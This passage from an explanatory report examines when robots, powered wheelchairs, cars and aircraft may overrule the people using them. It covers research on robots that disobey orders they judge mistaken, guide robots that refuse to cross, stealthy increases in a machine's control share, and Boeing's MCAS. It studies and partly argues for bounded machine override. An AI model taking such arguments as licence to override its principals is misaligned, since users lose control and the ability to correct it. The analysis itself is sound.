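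*R*(*a*) = *θ* · *φ*(*a*)

Here *φ*(*a*) lists the action's features, such as how long a route takes, and *θ* is how much she cares about each one. She knows *θ* but sometimes gives a poor order. The probability that she orders *a* is proportional to exp(*R*(*a*)/*β*), so she almost always chooses the best action when *β* is close to zero and chooses at random when it is very large. The robot estimates *θ* from her orders so far and does whatever that estimate rates highest. The benefit of letting it do so is

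*Δ* = E[*R*(robot's action) − *R*(her order)]

where E means the average over everything that might happen. For a robot that always obeys, *Δ* is zero. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot has the right model and makes the best use of the evidence, *Δ* is never negative, and that such a robot is always obedient only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains, although the robot also takes longer to learn what she wants.

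A guide dog's disobedience can be defended because the dog knows something about the road that its handler does not. Milli and colleagues' robot can be defended without any such knowledge, because it gains by treating its user's unusual orders as slips and correcting them by her own standards.

Disobedience can leave the handler worse off than obedience if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose she usually takes the quickest route to work, and the robot learns that she dislikes long walks. One morning she orders a route that takes four minutes longer, to avoid a noisy building site that drowns out the traffic. The robot's model doesn't include noise, so it treats her order as a mistake and takes the quick route. This saves her four minutes but exposes her to noise she would have walked six extra minutes to avoid, so she is the equivalent of two minutes worse off than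 if the robot had obeyed.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Robots missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient robots, while those with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often and still did better than obedient ones. Misjudging how often the person makes mistakes mattered less, and it did not change the robot's actions when the robot estimated preferences by maximum likelihood, a standard method.

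Milli and colleagues also suggest a safeguard. A robot that estimates a person's preferences by maximum likelihood should nearly always agree with an order when it has seen only that order, since some set of preferences will usually make it the best choice. In their simulation, the robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked whether it agreed with each one taken alone. If it often disagreed, its model was probably missing something, so it went on obeying. Robots whose models lacked relevant features did better with this check, and the others did no worse. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

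Later researchers have built on both approaches. Mirsky extends Briggs and Scheutz's checks from single orders to whole plans, and Slavkovik and colleagues add the user's right to insist. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) built a simulation in which software agents learn when to refuse, and scored the agents on both safety and a simulated user's trust.

### Does the machine know better?

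All of these arguments depend on the machine being right where the person is wrong, and most of them assume that it is. Hornig and Mirsky's guide always correctly identifies which steps are harmful. Mirsky and Stone say their challenge concerns "the robot's brains, not its eyes, ears, or body". Slavkovik and colleagues stipulate that a driver is running the red light.

At Pilot Dogs, a guide-dog school, the dog is a second check on a trained handler's judgement. The handler is responsible for deciding when it is safe to enter the road, and the dog for reacting to any car that then threatens them. The school warns that it is unreasonable to expect a dog to assess traffic accurately, and that "a correct response can never be guaranteed".

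One guide robot made the more basic error of treating its own handler as an obstacle. Hata, Trikasemsak and colleagues (2024), in *See Spot Guide*, fitted a handle to Spot, a large four-legged industrial robot. In pilot tests the handle was too short, so handlers drifted into view of a camera while turning. Because the robot is built to move away from obstacles, its movements became increasingly erratic and endangered the handlers, and the team had to lengthen the handle.

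Mirsky and Stone reply that engineers can work on perception separately. Much of the engineering can be separated, but a robot cannot decide whether to refuse without knowing how far to trust its sensors. In Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation, four trained agents obeyed and caused harm on fewer than 2% of risky orders when the kinds of user were familiar. With unfamiliar users and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates, this rose to 8–11%, even though the agents refused far more often. One agent had a fixed ban on obeying high-risk orders. Kuzmenko and Shvai write in their summary that this method eliminates unsafe obedience, but the agent still caused harm on 1.3% of risky orders in familiar conditions and 8.3% in unfamiliar ones.

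A guide robot can justifiably refuse to cross if it has evidence that its handler lacks and can act on it in a way that does little damage if the robot is wrong. It does not have to know more than she does about everything. At the kerb, a mistaken refusal usually means a short wait, while mistaken obedience could kill her. Frequent mistaken refusals do more harm, as with a car that will not start. This argument supports standing still on the pavement much more than pulling her somewhere else, because a robot that is wrong about the danger might pull her into a real one. Stopping is also dangerous in the middle of the road.

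Unlike a guide dog, a robot can also say what it has detected. If it tells the handler that a car is coming from the left, she then has the information that justified the refusal and can compare it with what she hears. *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (Kim, Walker and Byrd, 2025) reports that explanations and the ability to customise the robot mattered to the 18 blind or visually impaired people who tried the study's four-legged robot. In Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation, agents that could not ask for clarification or suggest an alternative became much worse at telling when a refusal was justified.

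People seem to accept a robot's refusal when the danger is obvious. Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to rate a robot's responses in ten written scenarios, such as a supervisor telling it to lift a crate above its rated capacity. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 for a robot that obeyed, 6.11 for one that refused and expressed concern about people getting hurt, and 6.20 for one that refused and offered a safer alternative. But every order in the study was clearly risky, so the results do not show how people would react to a robot that refused by mistake.

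People may react badly even when the robot's choice does no harm. Mayol-Cuevas (2022), in *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes experiments with a handheld robot that helps people place tiles in a pattern. In one, the robot refuses to pick up a black tile that the pattern does not need, and points to the red ones. In another, it infers from the user's gaze where they want to put a block and deliberately puts it in a different but equally correct place. This frustrated users, although the task did not suffer. A guide robot that chose an equally good route against its handler's wishes may well frustrate the handler too.

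Blind handlers are best placed to judge a guide robot's refusals. Hata and colleagues' 21 participants were nearly all sighted, and their tasks tested the handle and a voice app. *GuideNav* (2025) describes a more suitable set-up. Three experienced guide-dog handlers tried a robot in the field, and a blindfolded trainer then took it round a standard guide-dog evaluation course while another trainer assessed it. Researchers could add Pilot Dogs' drill to such a course, along with some staged refusals on an empty road. They could then measure how often the robot was right to refuse, and whether handlers could tell when it was wrong.

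## A wheelchair corrects its user's steering: measuring agency gained and lost

A powered wheelchair that corrects its user's steering also carries her, so she cannot let go of it and walk on, as a blind handler can when a guide robot refuses to move. If the chair turns away from a doorway, she turns with it. But without the chair she might never have got near the doorway, so the same machine can both add to her agency and take some of it away. Engineers and economists have tried to measure both effects.

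### Blending and filtering

In shared control, the user and the machine steer together. The simplest method takes a weighted average of their commands:

*a* = *α* × *a*(machine) + (1 − *α*) × *a*(user)

When *α* is 0 the user steers alone, and when it is 1 the machine steers alone. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, used this formula to set the direction of a robot arm, while the user's joystick controlled its speed. In a wheelchair that worked the same way, the user might push straight ahead while the machine steered 90 degrees left. The chair would then head about 18 degrees left with *α* at 0.25, 45 degrees at 0.5 and 72 degrees at 0.75.

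Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoNav Chair*, blend routes instead. The user picks a destination on a screen and the chair plans a route, but she can push the joystick at any time. The chair predicts where her commands would take her and mixes that path with its own. Her share grows with the number of commands she gives in a set period, so the chair treats persistence as a sign that she means it. (The paper prints her share as 1 − *e*^*k* for *k* commands, which would be negative. The intended formula is presumably 1 − *e*^−*k*, which gives her 63% after one command and 95% after three.)

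A safety filter leaves the user's command alone unless it would cause a collision, and then substitutes the closest safe command. For example, a chair that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared can stop within *d* metres if it is travelling at √*d* metres per second or less. If the user drives at a wall at 0.8 metres per second, the filter does nothing when the wall is a metre away. It limits the chair to 0.5 metres per second at 25 centimetres and to 0.2 at 4 centimetres. The CoNav Chair's planner has a similar limit, since it may only choose positions that it calculates to be free of obstacles.

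Blending slightly changes most of the user's commands, whereas a filter changes few but gives her no way past it. If she wants to push a swing door open with her footrests and the filter treats the door as a wall, it overrides her. Blending is harder to classify. Straightening her path carries out her choice if she only wants to reach the lift, but replaces it if she is keeping close to the wall so that a friend can walk beside her.

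Kille, Panchea and colleagues (2026) write in *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction* that their shared control does not override the user's commands, because it only adds a turn to hers. But if she turns right and the wheelchair adds an equal turn to the left, she goes straight, much as a driver does when a car suppresses her steering.

### What happened when people tried it

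Xu and colleagues asked 21 people to drive the CoNav Chair down a 25-metre corridor, zigzagging between eight whiteboards and two inflatable dummies. Each person made two runs in each mode.

| | Manual | Shared control | Fully autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 92.1 seconds | 72.5 seconds | 72.8 seconds |
| Total collisions | 27 | 18 | 158 |
| Joystick use | 61.2% | 14.0% | None |
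| People who liked it best | 6 | 15 | 0 |

Shared control clearly saved time and effort. The evidence that it prevented collisions is weaker, because the difference between 18 and 27 was not statistically significant. Everyone drove manually first and used shared control last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The average times leave out nine runs that ended early in a collision, five of them under shared control.

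The 158 collisions in autonomous operation show how a safety filter can fail. The planner was supposed to choose only obstacle-free positions, but it could avoid only the obstacles it had located correctly.

None of the participants was disabled, and 95% had never used a wheelchair. Those who had used a wheelchair or joystick before were more likely to prefer manual control, so people who drive a chair every day may want less help than this group did. Some participants also complained of a delay. They pushed the joystick again before the chair had responded, and then it turned too far.

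Collier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive robot arm for three weeks. Full automation took much less effort, but average satisfaction was higher with manual control. In *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025), wheelchair users operated a robot arm under shared control, and one comment was that "it did what it wanted".

Kille and colleagues directly measured the sense of agency, a person's experience of controlling what happens. Eighteen people pushed a powered wheelchair from one doorway to another 15 times without help, and the system calculated each person's average path. It then steered towards that path, either with constant help or with help that eased off to nothing halfway and returned near the end.

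On a seven-point scale, the sense of agency averaged 5.69 without help, 4.81 with constant help and 5.48 when the help eased off. Some participants felt that constant help put the chair on rails, even though it steered them along their own usual path. Accuracy at the end hardly differed between the three conditions, so constant help reduced the sense of agency without improving the result. The participants pushed the chair, as a carer would, and someone sitting in it might feel differently.

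### Counting the places a person can reach

A designer might also want to measure what the user can actually do, however she feels about it. Economists face a similar problem when they compare how much freedom different sets of options give. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three conditions. Applied to places that a wheelchair user can reach, they are:

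- Any one place on its own gives as much freedom as any other.
- Two places give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new place to two lists, or removing a place they share, does not change which list gives more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu prove that counting the options is the only ranking that meets all three conditions. If the library alone gives as much freedom as the park alone, then the library and shop together give as much as the park and shop. Swapping one place for another therefore never changes the amount of freedom. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting options a "naive principle".

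Empowerment, which the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, extends the idea to a world where actions do not always work. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives their definition:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is a sequence of the person's actions and *S* is what she observes afterwards. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *S*. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions.

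Mutual information equals *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*), the uncertainty about where she will end up minus the uncertainty that remains once her actions are known. In a deterministic world the second term is zero, because each sequence of actions leads to one place. *H*(*S*) is greatest, at log₂ *n* bits, when she is equally likely to go to any of the *n* places she can reach, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable places.

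Suppose a woman can reach four places without a wheelchair and 16 with one, and a safety filter then blocks two:

| | Places she can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| No chair | 4 | 2 bits |
| Chair without a filter | 16 | 4 bits |
| Chair with a filter | 14 | About 3.8 bits |

The chair adds 2 bits and the filter removes about 0.2. Because the scale is logarithmic, blocking two places removes more bits when she can reach fewer to start with. If she could reach only four, she would lose one bit. This is sensible, since a ban usually matters more to someone with few alternatives.

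Empowerment also accounts for unreliable machines, which simple counting does not. If a chair can go to two rooms but takes her to the wrong one a tenth of the time, she has about 0.53 bits of empowerment instead of 1. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, add that the person must be able to sense the effect of her actions. If she could not tell the two rooms apart, she would have no empowerment.

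A designer could use the same units to decide when a filter should act. Suppose one of the 16 places is beside an open stairwell, and a fall would leave her unable to go anywhere, which is 0 bits. Blocking that place leaves 15 others, or 3.91 bits. If she goes there and the chance of a fall is *p*, she can expect 4 × (1 − *p*) bits afterwards. Blocking the place therefore leaves her with more expected bits if *p* is above about 2.3%. This quantifies the argument that restricting someone now can protect her agency later. But the calculation leaves out whether she knows about the stairwell, which a soft paternalist would ask first.

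### When the blocked place is her front door

Now suppose that one of the two places the filter blocks is her own front door, because the filter mistakes the raised threshold for a dangerous step. She can still reach 14 places, so her empowerment is about 3.8 bits, the same as if the two blocked places were corners of a car park she never uses.

Looking further ahead helps only a little. If the calculation includes the rooms behind the door, blocking the door counts as a greater loss, but an office block with 40 rooms would also count for more than her home.

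The choice of baseline can also hide the loss. A manufacturer could correctly say that a chair that will not take her home still gives her ten more places than no chair. But the filter's effect is the drop from 16 places to 14, and the motor's benefits do not justify that loss.

Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, objects that counting options ignores how good they are, so three dreadful options would give as much freedom as three excellent ones. Before Pattanaik and Xu published their theorem, Sen argued in a lecture, *Freedom of Choice* (1987), that freedom depends on what people can do with what they have. If two people own identical bicycles but one is disabled, they may differ greatly in how freely they can move about. Adding up different abilities requires someone to decide how much each is worth, which Sen calls "inescapably evaluational".

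Sen also thinks it can matter who takes an option away. One person's deliberate violation of another's freedom may deserve special attention even if what people can do overall stays much the same. A flat battery and a care home's map of forbidden areas might put the same two places out of reach. Empowerment would be 3.8 bits in both cases, but only the map raises a question about authority.

One advantage of counting places is that the designer does not have to decide which of them are good for the user, and so cannot use the measure to impose a view of how she should live. Any correction for the front door should therefore use her preferences rather than the designer's.

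### Adding what the user wants

*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) reviews several ways of taking preferences into account. One is to judge a set of options by the option the person most prefers. If the user wants to go home, her score then drops when she can no longer reach the front door, but a chair that could only go home would score as well as one that could go anywhere.

Another approach allows for changes in what she wants. One set of options gives her at least as much freedom as another only if, for every preference she might have, its best option is at least as good as the other's. In a version by the economist Kenneth Arrow, each preference has a probability, and the value of the set's best option is averaged across preferences using those probabilities as weights.

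Suppose she wants to go home on 70% of her journeys, to the library on 29% and to a corner of the car park on 1%. Reaching the place she wants is worth 10 points, and the next best place is worth 2. Filter A blocks her front door and a shed, while filter B blocks two corners of the car park, including the one she sometimes wants.

| Method | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 14 places | 14 places |
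| Best option when she wants to go home | 2 | 10 |
| Best option under every preference | Better for the car park | Better for home |
| Arrow's average | 4.4 | 9.92 |

If the ranking must hold under every preference, a journey she makes once in a hundred times is enough to leave the two filters unranked. Arrow's average clearly favours filter B, but somebody has to supply the probability of each preference. Foster notes that if the designer treats every possible preference as equally likely, the method can reduce to counting options.

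The chair could estimate the probabilities from her past journeys, but this would undervalue places she rarely needs yet badly wants to be able to reach, such as a hospital or a friend's house on the day she leaves her husband. It would be better to ask her which places matter most. On the way to those places, the filter could warn her instead of blocking her, unless she would endanger someone else.

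*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chat assistants, moves further from counting by basing its definition of empowerment on a person's own values. Under that definition, a wheelchair user who can no longer reach her front door could be disempowered, however many other places she can reach. But the definition concerns outcomes, not capacities, so she might gradually lose the skill to steer for herself without counting as disempowered.

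### Assistants that maximise empowerment

Some researchers use empowerment as a goal for machines as well as a measure. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed an assistant that increases a person's empowerment without inferring her goal. This avoids the risk of inferring the wrong one, as Mohammed's robot may have done when it inferred that he wanted his bag for the cigarettes.

It matters a great deal whose empowerment the machine maximises. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) contrasts simulated agents that maximise their own empowerment with altruistic ones that maximise another agent's. A wheelchair that maximised its own empowerment would have an incentive to keep control of the steering.

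Even an altruistic chair might serve its user badly, because people often give up options to get what they want. When the user goes to bed, for example, she gives up easy access to other places. A chair that only maximised the number of places she could reach might leave her by the lifts instead.

Helping a user can also reduce other people's agency. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares, where walls and boxes could block the way. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts and shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

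| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach, or stood in a narrow gap. One kind of assistant left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them never helped the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistants that inferred goals froze the bystander so often because they treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The assistants that maximised empowerment instead expected the bystander to move at random.

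The comparison with a random assistant makes some of these results hard to interpret. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander, so one that leaves the box alone counts as disempowering the bystander, even though it only failed to help. The assistants that parked on the bystander's goal actually blocked the way, which makes them a better model for a wheelchair that waits in a shared doorway because its user may want to go either way.

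Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original method had disempowered the bystander, the new method increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. The sum gave both people equal weight, and the researchers acknowledge no weighting is obviously right. A care home would have to decide how much one resident's convenience should count against another's access to the corridor.

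### Having control and feeling in control

Empowerment and the sense of agency are connected, but one can change without the other. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) reports research in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. The people in Kille and colleagues' study could reach the same doorway with or without constant help, but they felt less in control with it. Conversely, a woman whose chair would refuse to take her home may feel completely in control until she tries to go there.

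Researchers usually measure the feeling of agency with questionnaires. Collier and colleagues asked 24 people whether the robot arm moved "as if it was obeying my will". They also describe an indirect method in which people estimate the delay between their action and its effect, which they tend to judge as shorter when they caused the effect themselves. One theory holds that the feeling weakens when an action's result differs noticeably from what the person expected. Collier and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot could monitor the angle between the movement a user asks for and the movement it makes.

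In Collier and colleagues' study, people's sense of agency fell as the machine's share of control rose, while the arm's path became shorter. The correlation between path length and sense of agency was 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer path. But Collier and colleagues also cite studies in which automation strengthened the sense of agency, including one in which people credited themselves with improvements that came from assistance they knew about.

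When the machine's share of control differed by only 0.1 between two attempts, most of Collier and colleagues' participants thought the shares were equal. A manufacturer could exploit this by increasing the machine's share in small steps without many users noticing. If the chair kept steering a user away from places she wanted to go, it would override her choices whether or not she noticed.

Letting users set the machine's share of control is a partial safeguard. Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for this, which started at 0.5. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials, and in two thirds of trials the dial wasn't moved during the trial. The researchers acknowledge that the starting position may have influenced participants. A wheelchair user with such a dial would have authority over the steering, but the manufacturer's default might still determine how much of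 it she does.

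## Cars and aircraft that overrule the person at the controls

An error by a car's automated system can kill the driver and people outside the car, so governments have written rules about when a car may act against its driver. One of the most detailed is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate at up to 130 km/h on motorways.

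The driver must stay belted in the seat and ready to take over, but does not have to watch the road. British law treats a car as driving itself only if nobody needs to control or monitor it. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, cars approved under Regulation 157 for use in the UK should meet that test.

In regulators' documents, a driver overrides the system by taking control from it. This report has so far used "override" in the opposite direction, for robots and wheelchairs that overrule a person. In that sense, a car overrides the driver when it cancels what the driver is doing.

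### The rule and its exception

According to the regulation's introduction, there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time". The detailed provisions give the driver less than that:

1. If the driver turns the wheel with enough force for long enough, the driver's steering takes precedence.
2. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the driver's braking takes precedence.
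3. If the driver presses the accelerator, the car may speed up, but not if the system would then stop meeting the regulation's requirements, which include avoiding preventable collisions.
4. Despite the first three provisions, the car may reduce or suppress any input if it detects that the input is creating an imminent collision risk.
5. If the driver tries to switch the system off during an emergency manoeuvre, the car may wait until the risk has gone.

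The fourth provision, paragraph 6.3.6, is a defeater. Suppose a driver looks up from a film and pulls the wheel to change lanes without noticing a motorcyclist alongside. The car detects the motorcyclist and stays in its lane. The harm principle supports overriding the driver, because the motorcyclist has not agreed to the risk. If the driver were alone and about to hit a concrete barrier, the same act would be paternalistic, though it would still resemble Mill's example of grabbing a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge.

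Paragraph 6.3.6 permits the car to suppress an input but does not require it to. Two cars approved under the same regulation could therefore respond differently to the same pull on the wheel, and a driver who hired one after years of owning the other might not know about the difference.

The introduction and the exception contradict each other. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a British proposal from May 2026 to change "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction. This change would not remove the contradiction, because the fifth provision also lets the car delay deactivation. The introduction would be more accurate if it said that drivers can take over at any time except when the car detects that taking over would cause a crash, or when the car is already trying to avoid one.

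### When a collision counts as imminent

Under the regulation, a collision risk is imminent if a braking demand below 5 metres per second squared cannot prevent the collision. A car that brakes at a steady rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, *d* is 27.8² / 10, which is about 77 metres. If the car is closer than that to a stationary obstacle, the risk is imminent. The table also gives the minimum forward detection range that the regulation requires of the car's sensors.

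| Speed | Risk becomes imminent at | Time left at that speed | Minimum detection range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 28 metres | 1.7 seconds | 46 metres |
| 100 km/h | 77 metres | 2.8 seconds | 90 metres |
| 130 km/h | 130 metres | 3.6 seconds | 150 metres |

These distances exclude the time the car needs to recognise the obstacle and apply the brakes. At 100 km/h, half a second's delay adds 14 metres. A car with the minimum range would then have no time to brake gently for a stopped lorry and would go straight into an emergency manoeuvre.

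A car reaches the limit much later when the vehicle ahead is moving. If a car doing 100 km/h closes on a lorry doing a steady 80 km/h, only the difference in speed matters, so the risk becomes imminent when the car is about 3 metres behind the lorry.

Most cars can brake harder than 5 metres per second squared on a dry road. At 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 100 km/h stops in 48 metres. The car may therefore suppress an input about a second before a crash becomes unavoidable. This is sensible because an override that started later would often fail.

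The definition is based only on braking, although drivers also avoid crashes by steering. At 60 metres from a stopped lorry, the risk counts as imminent even if the next lane is empty and the driver is already moving into it. The car is not allowed to block that swerve, because paragraph 6.3.6 applies only when the driver's input causes the risk.

A driver who has seen something the sensors missed gets less protection. Suppose she steers into the crash barrier to avoid a person lying in the road. The car may suppress her steering because it creates an imminent collision with an obstacle, even though she has chosen the lesser harm. Unlike a guide robot's handler at a busy kerb, she has information the machine lacks, but the regulation makes no exception for her.

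### Whether the driver means it

A hand can knock a steering wheel by accident, and a driver who wakes with a start may grab it. The regulation therefore requires a threshold of force and duration, which must vary with whether the driver is attentive. The car treats the driver as attentive if at least one of these is true:

- The driver is looking mainly at the road ahead.
- The driver is looking at the rear-view mirrors.
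- The driver's head movements show that they are attending mainly to driving.

Manufacturers may use other criteria if they are equally safe. The regulation does not set a figure for the threshold or specify how it should change, but the obvious design would require a firmer or longer pull from a driver who has not been watching the road. This works like Feinberg's sliding scale, with the driver's gaze as evidence of how informed the choice is. The evidence is weak because a driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else. But a firmer pull is a small burden and, unlike answering a care robot's question, takes almost no time.

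The car checks separately whether the driver is available. If it cannot confirm this, it gives a warning and then, within 15 seconds, prompts the driver to take over. If nobody responds, it can begin stopping ten seconds after that prompt. Stopping for a driver who has passed out is not an override, just as calling an ambulance for an unconscious man is not. A driver who recovers can still take control before the car has stopped.

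### What the car records

A data store records each time the car reduces or suppresses a driver's input, with the date, the time to within a second and the software version. This is a safeguard because an investigator can find out whether the car overruled its driver just before a crash, and a regulator could discover that one model overrules drivers far more often than others.

The entry does not have to show whether the car was right to suppress the driver's input. The regulation lists eight reasons that the car must distinguish between when it asks the driver to take over, but none for suppressing an input. It also does not require this log to record how hard the driver pulled, how much of that force the car cancelled or what the sensors had detected. A separate crash recorder may hold some of this, but if the car wrongly stopped a driver from changing lanes and nobody was hurt, the only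 trace might be a time and a code, which is less than the robot dog that responds to falls records.

### Later amendments and the 2026 regulation

Later amendments have not changed the exception. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four supplements adopted up to 2025, on matters such as recording abandoned lane changes, electromagnetic interference and the roads on which heavy vehicles may change lanes. A UN working party approved further changes in September 2026, for a vote in March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, these concern safety management and cars that can use the system in several countries.

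On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules are expected to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). In July, the United Nations (2026) notified countries of the text as draft Regulation 185, which counts as adopted unless they block it within six months.

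Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, explains that these systems must include safeguards against foreseeable misuse, "such as disabling manual controls" while the system is driving. Regulation 157 lets the driver take over by steering, except when the input is dangerous. Under the draft, a manufacturer could design a car to ignore the steering wheel until the system had handed over control.

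This is easy to justify in a driverless taxi, where the person beside the steering wheel may be drunk or a child, but harder to justify for a licensed owner who sees a danger and finds the brake pedal does nothing. The draft also covers cars that drive themselves only in some conditions and otherwise need a person to take over, so manufacturers will have to plan for that owner.

Disabling the controls also leaves open what the car should do when an occupant tells it to stop. A passenger has authority over whether she stays in the car, even if she has none over the steering, which affects everyone on the road. A designer could disable the wheel and still treat "let me out" as an order to stop at the next safe place. If the car drove on to its destination, it would override her choice to leave, just as locking her in would.

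### Emergency braking and speed limits

Most drivers are more likely to be overridden by automatic emergency braking than by lane keeping. Under Regulation 157, switching off lane keeping must not switch off emergency braking, so the car may still brake by itself after the driver has taken back control.

The law usually lets the driver overrule the car. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible, and requires them to do so "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time". UN Regulation 152, on emergency braking in cars, lets the driver interrupt the braking by a deliberate act, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor, because this shows that the driver is aware of the emergency. A soft paternalist would approve, but the driver's awareness is no reason for the car to stop braking if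 the danger is to a pedestrian. A better reason to let the driver interrupt is that the car may have braked for nothing, and a driver who can see that the road is empty needs a way to correct the mistake.

Speed assistance is milder still. Under a 2019 EU regulation, new cars must tell drivers when they exceed the speed limit, for example by pushing back against the foot on the accelerator. Drivers can push through the resistance or switch the system off, though it comes back on at the next start. This is persuasion rather than override, because the car makes speeding slightly harder without preventing it. Since speeding endangers others, the harm principle would permit something stronger, but only if the car reads the limit correctly. A car that mistook a slip road's limit for the motorway's and held its driver to 50 km/h would create a new danger.

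False alarms are also an issue in the United States, where a federal standard will require emergency braking to work at up to 90 miles per hour. In November 2026, regulators proposed to move the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration says that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light in preliminary tests. The agency also asked for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

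Cars that meet the stricter standard could prevent crashes during the two-year delay. Almost all new light vehicles already have some form of emergency braking, so the loss is limited to crashes that better systems would prevent and current ones would not. Whether the delay is justified depends partly on false-positive data that the agency has yet to collect.

### Boeing's MCAS

Aircraft designers have more experience of such systems going wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS tilted part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

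Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that the sensor, which a repair company had calibrated wrongly, read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain could stop it by adjusting the tail with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds after he released the switch because the sensor reading was still wrong. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column would have stopped the tail from moving the wrong way, but it did not stop MCAS. The captain handed over to the first officer, who corrected the tail less each time, and they lost control.

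The pilots could override MCAS for good with a pair of switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail, but nobody had told them about the system. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement of the tail and respond within seconds, as they would to any fault that made it move by itself. US accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered how the other warnings set off by a failed sensor would affect pilots. The Lion Air crew had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and height readings at the same time.

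After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to recognise the fault and use the cut-out switches. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. A faulty sensor had again triggered MCAS. This crew did use the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the hand wheel that adjusts the tail against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. US investigators argued that the crew's handling, including leaving the engines at high thrust, also contributed.

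Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Before the FAA let it return to service in November 2020, it required several limits on MCAS:

- MCAS compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much.
- It acts only once each time the sensors detect that the nose is too high.
- It can never move the tail so far that pilots cannot control the aircraft with the column alone.
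- A warning appears when the sensors disagree, and pilots practise in a simulator before they fly the aircraft.

### The F-16's ground collision system

The US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system since 2014. NASA, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin developed it for pilots who lose consciousness in hard turns, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground.

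The designers of a collision-avoidance system for fighter jets ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. They were willing to accept crashes that the system could prevent only by interfering with normal flying. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them, losing its protection entirely.

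The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It waits until the last moment when the recovery would still clear the ground, then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and hands control back. Waiting this long also helps show whether the pilot has noticed the danger, because an alert pilot would normally have pulled up earlier. A pilot who disagrees can stop the recovery with a switch on the control stick.

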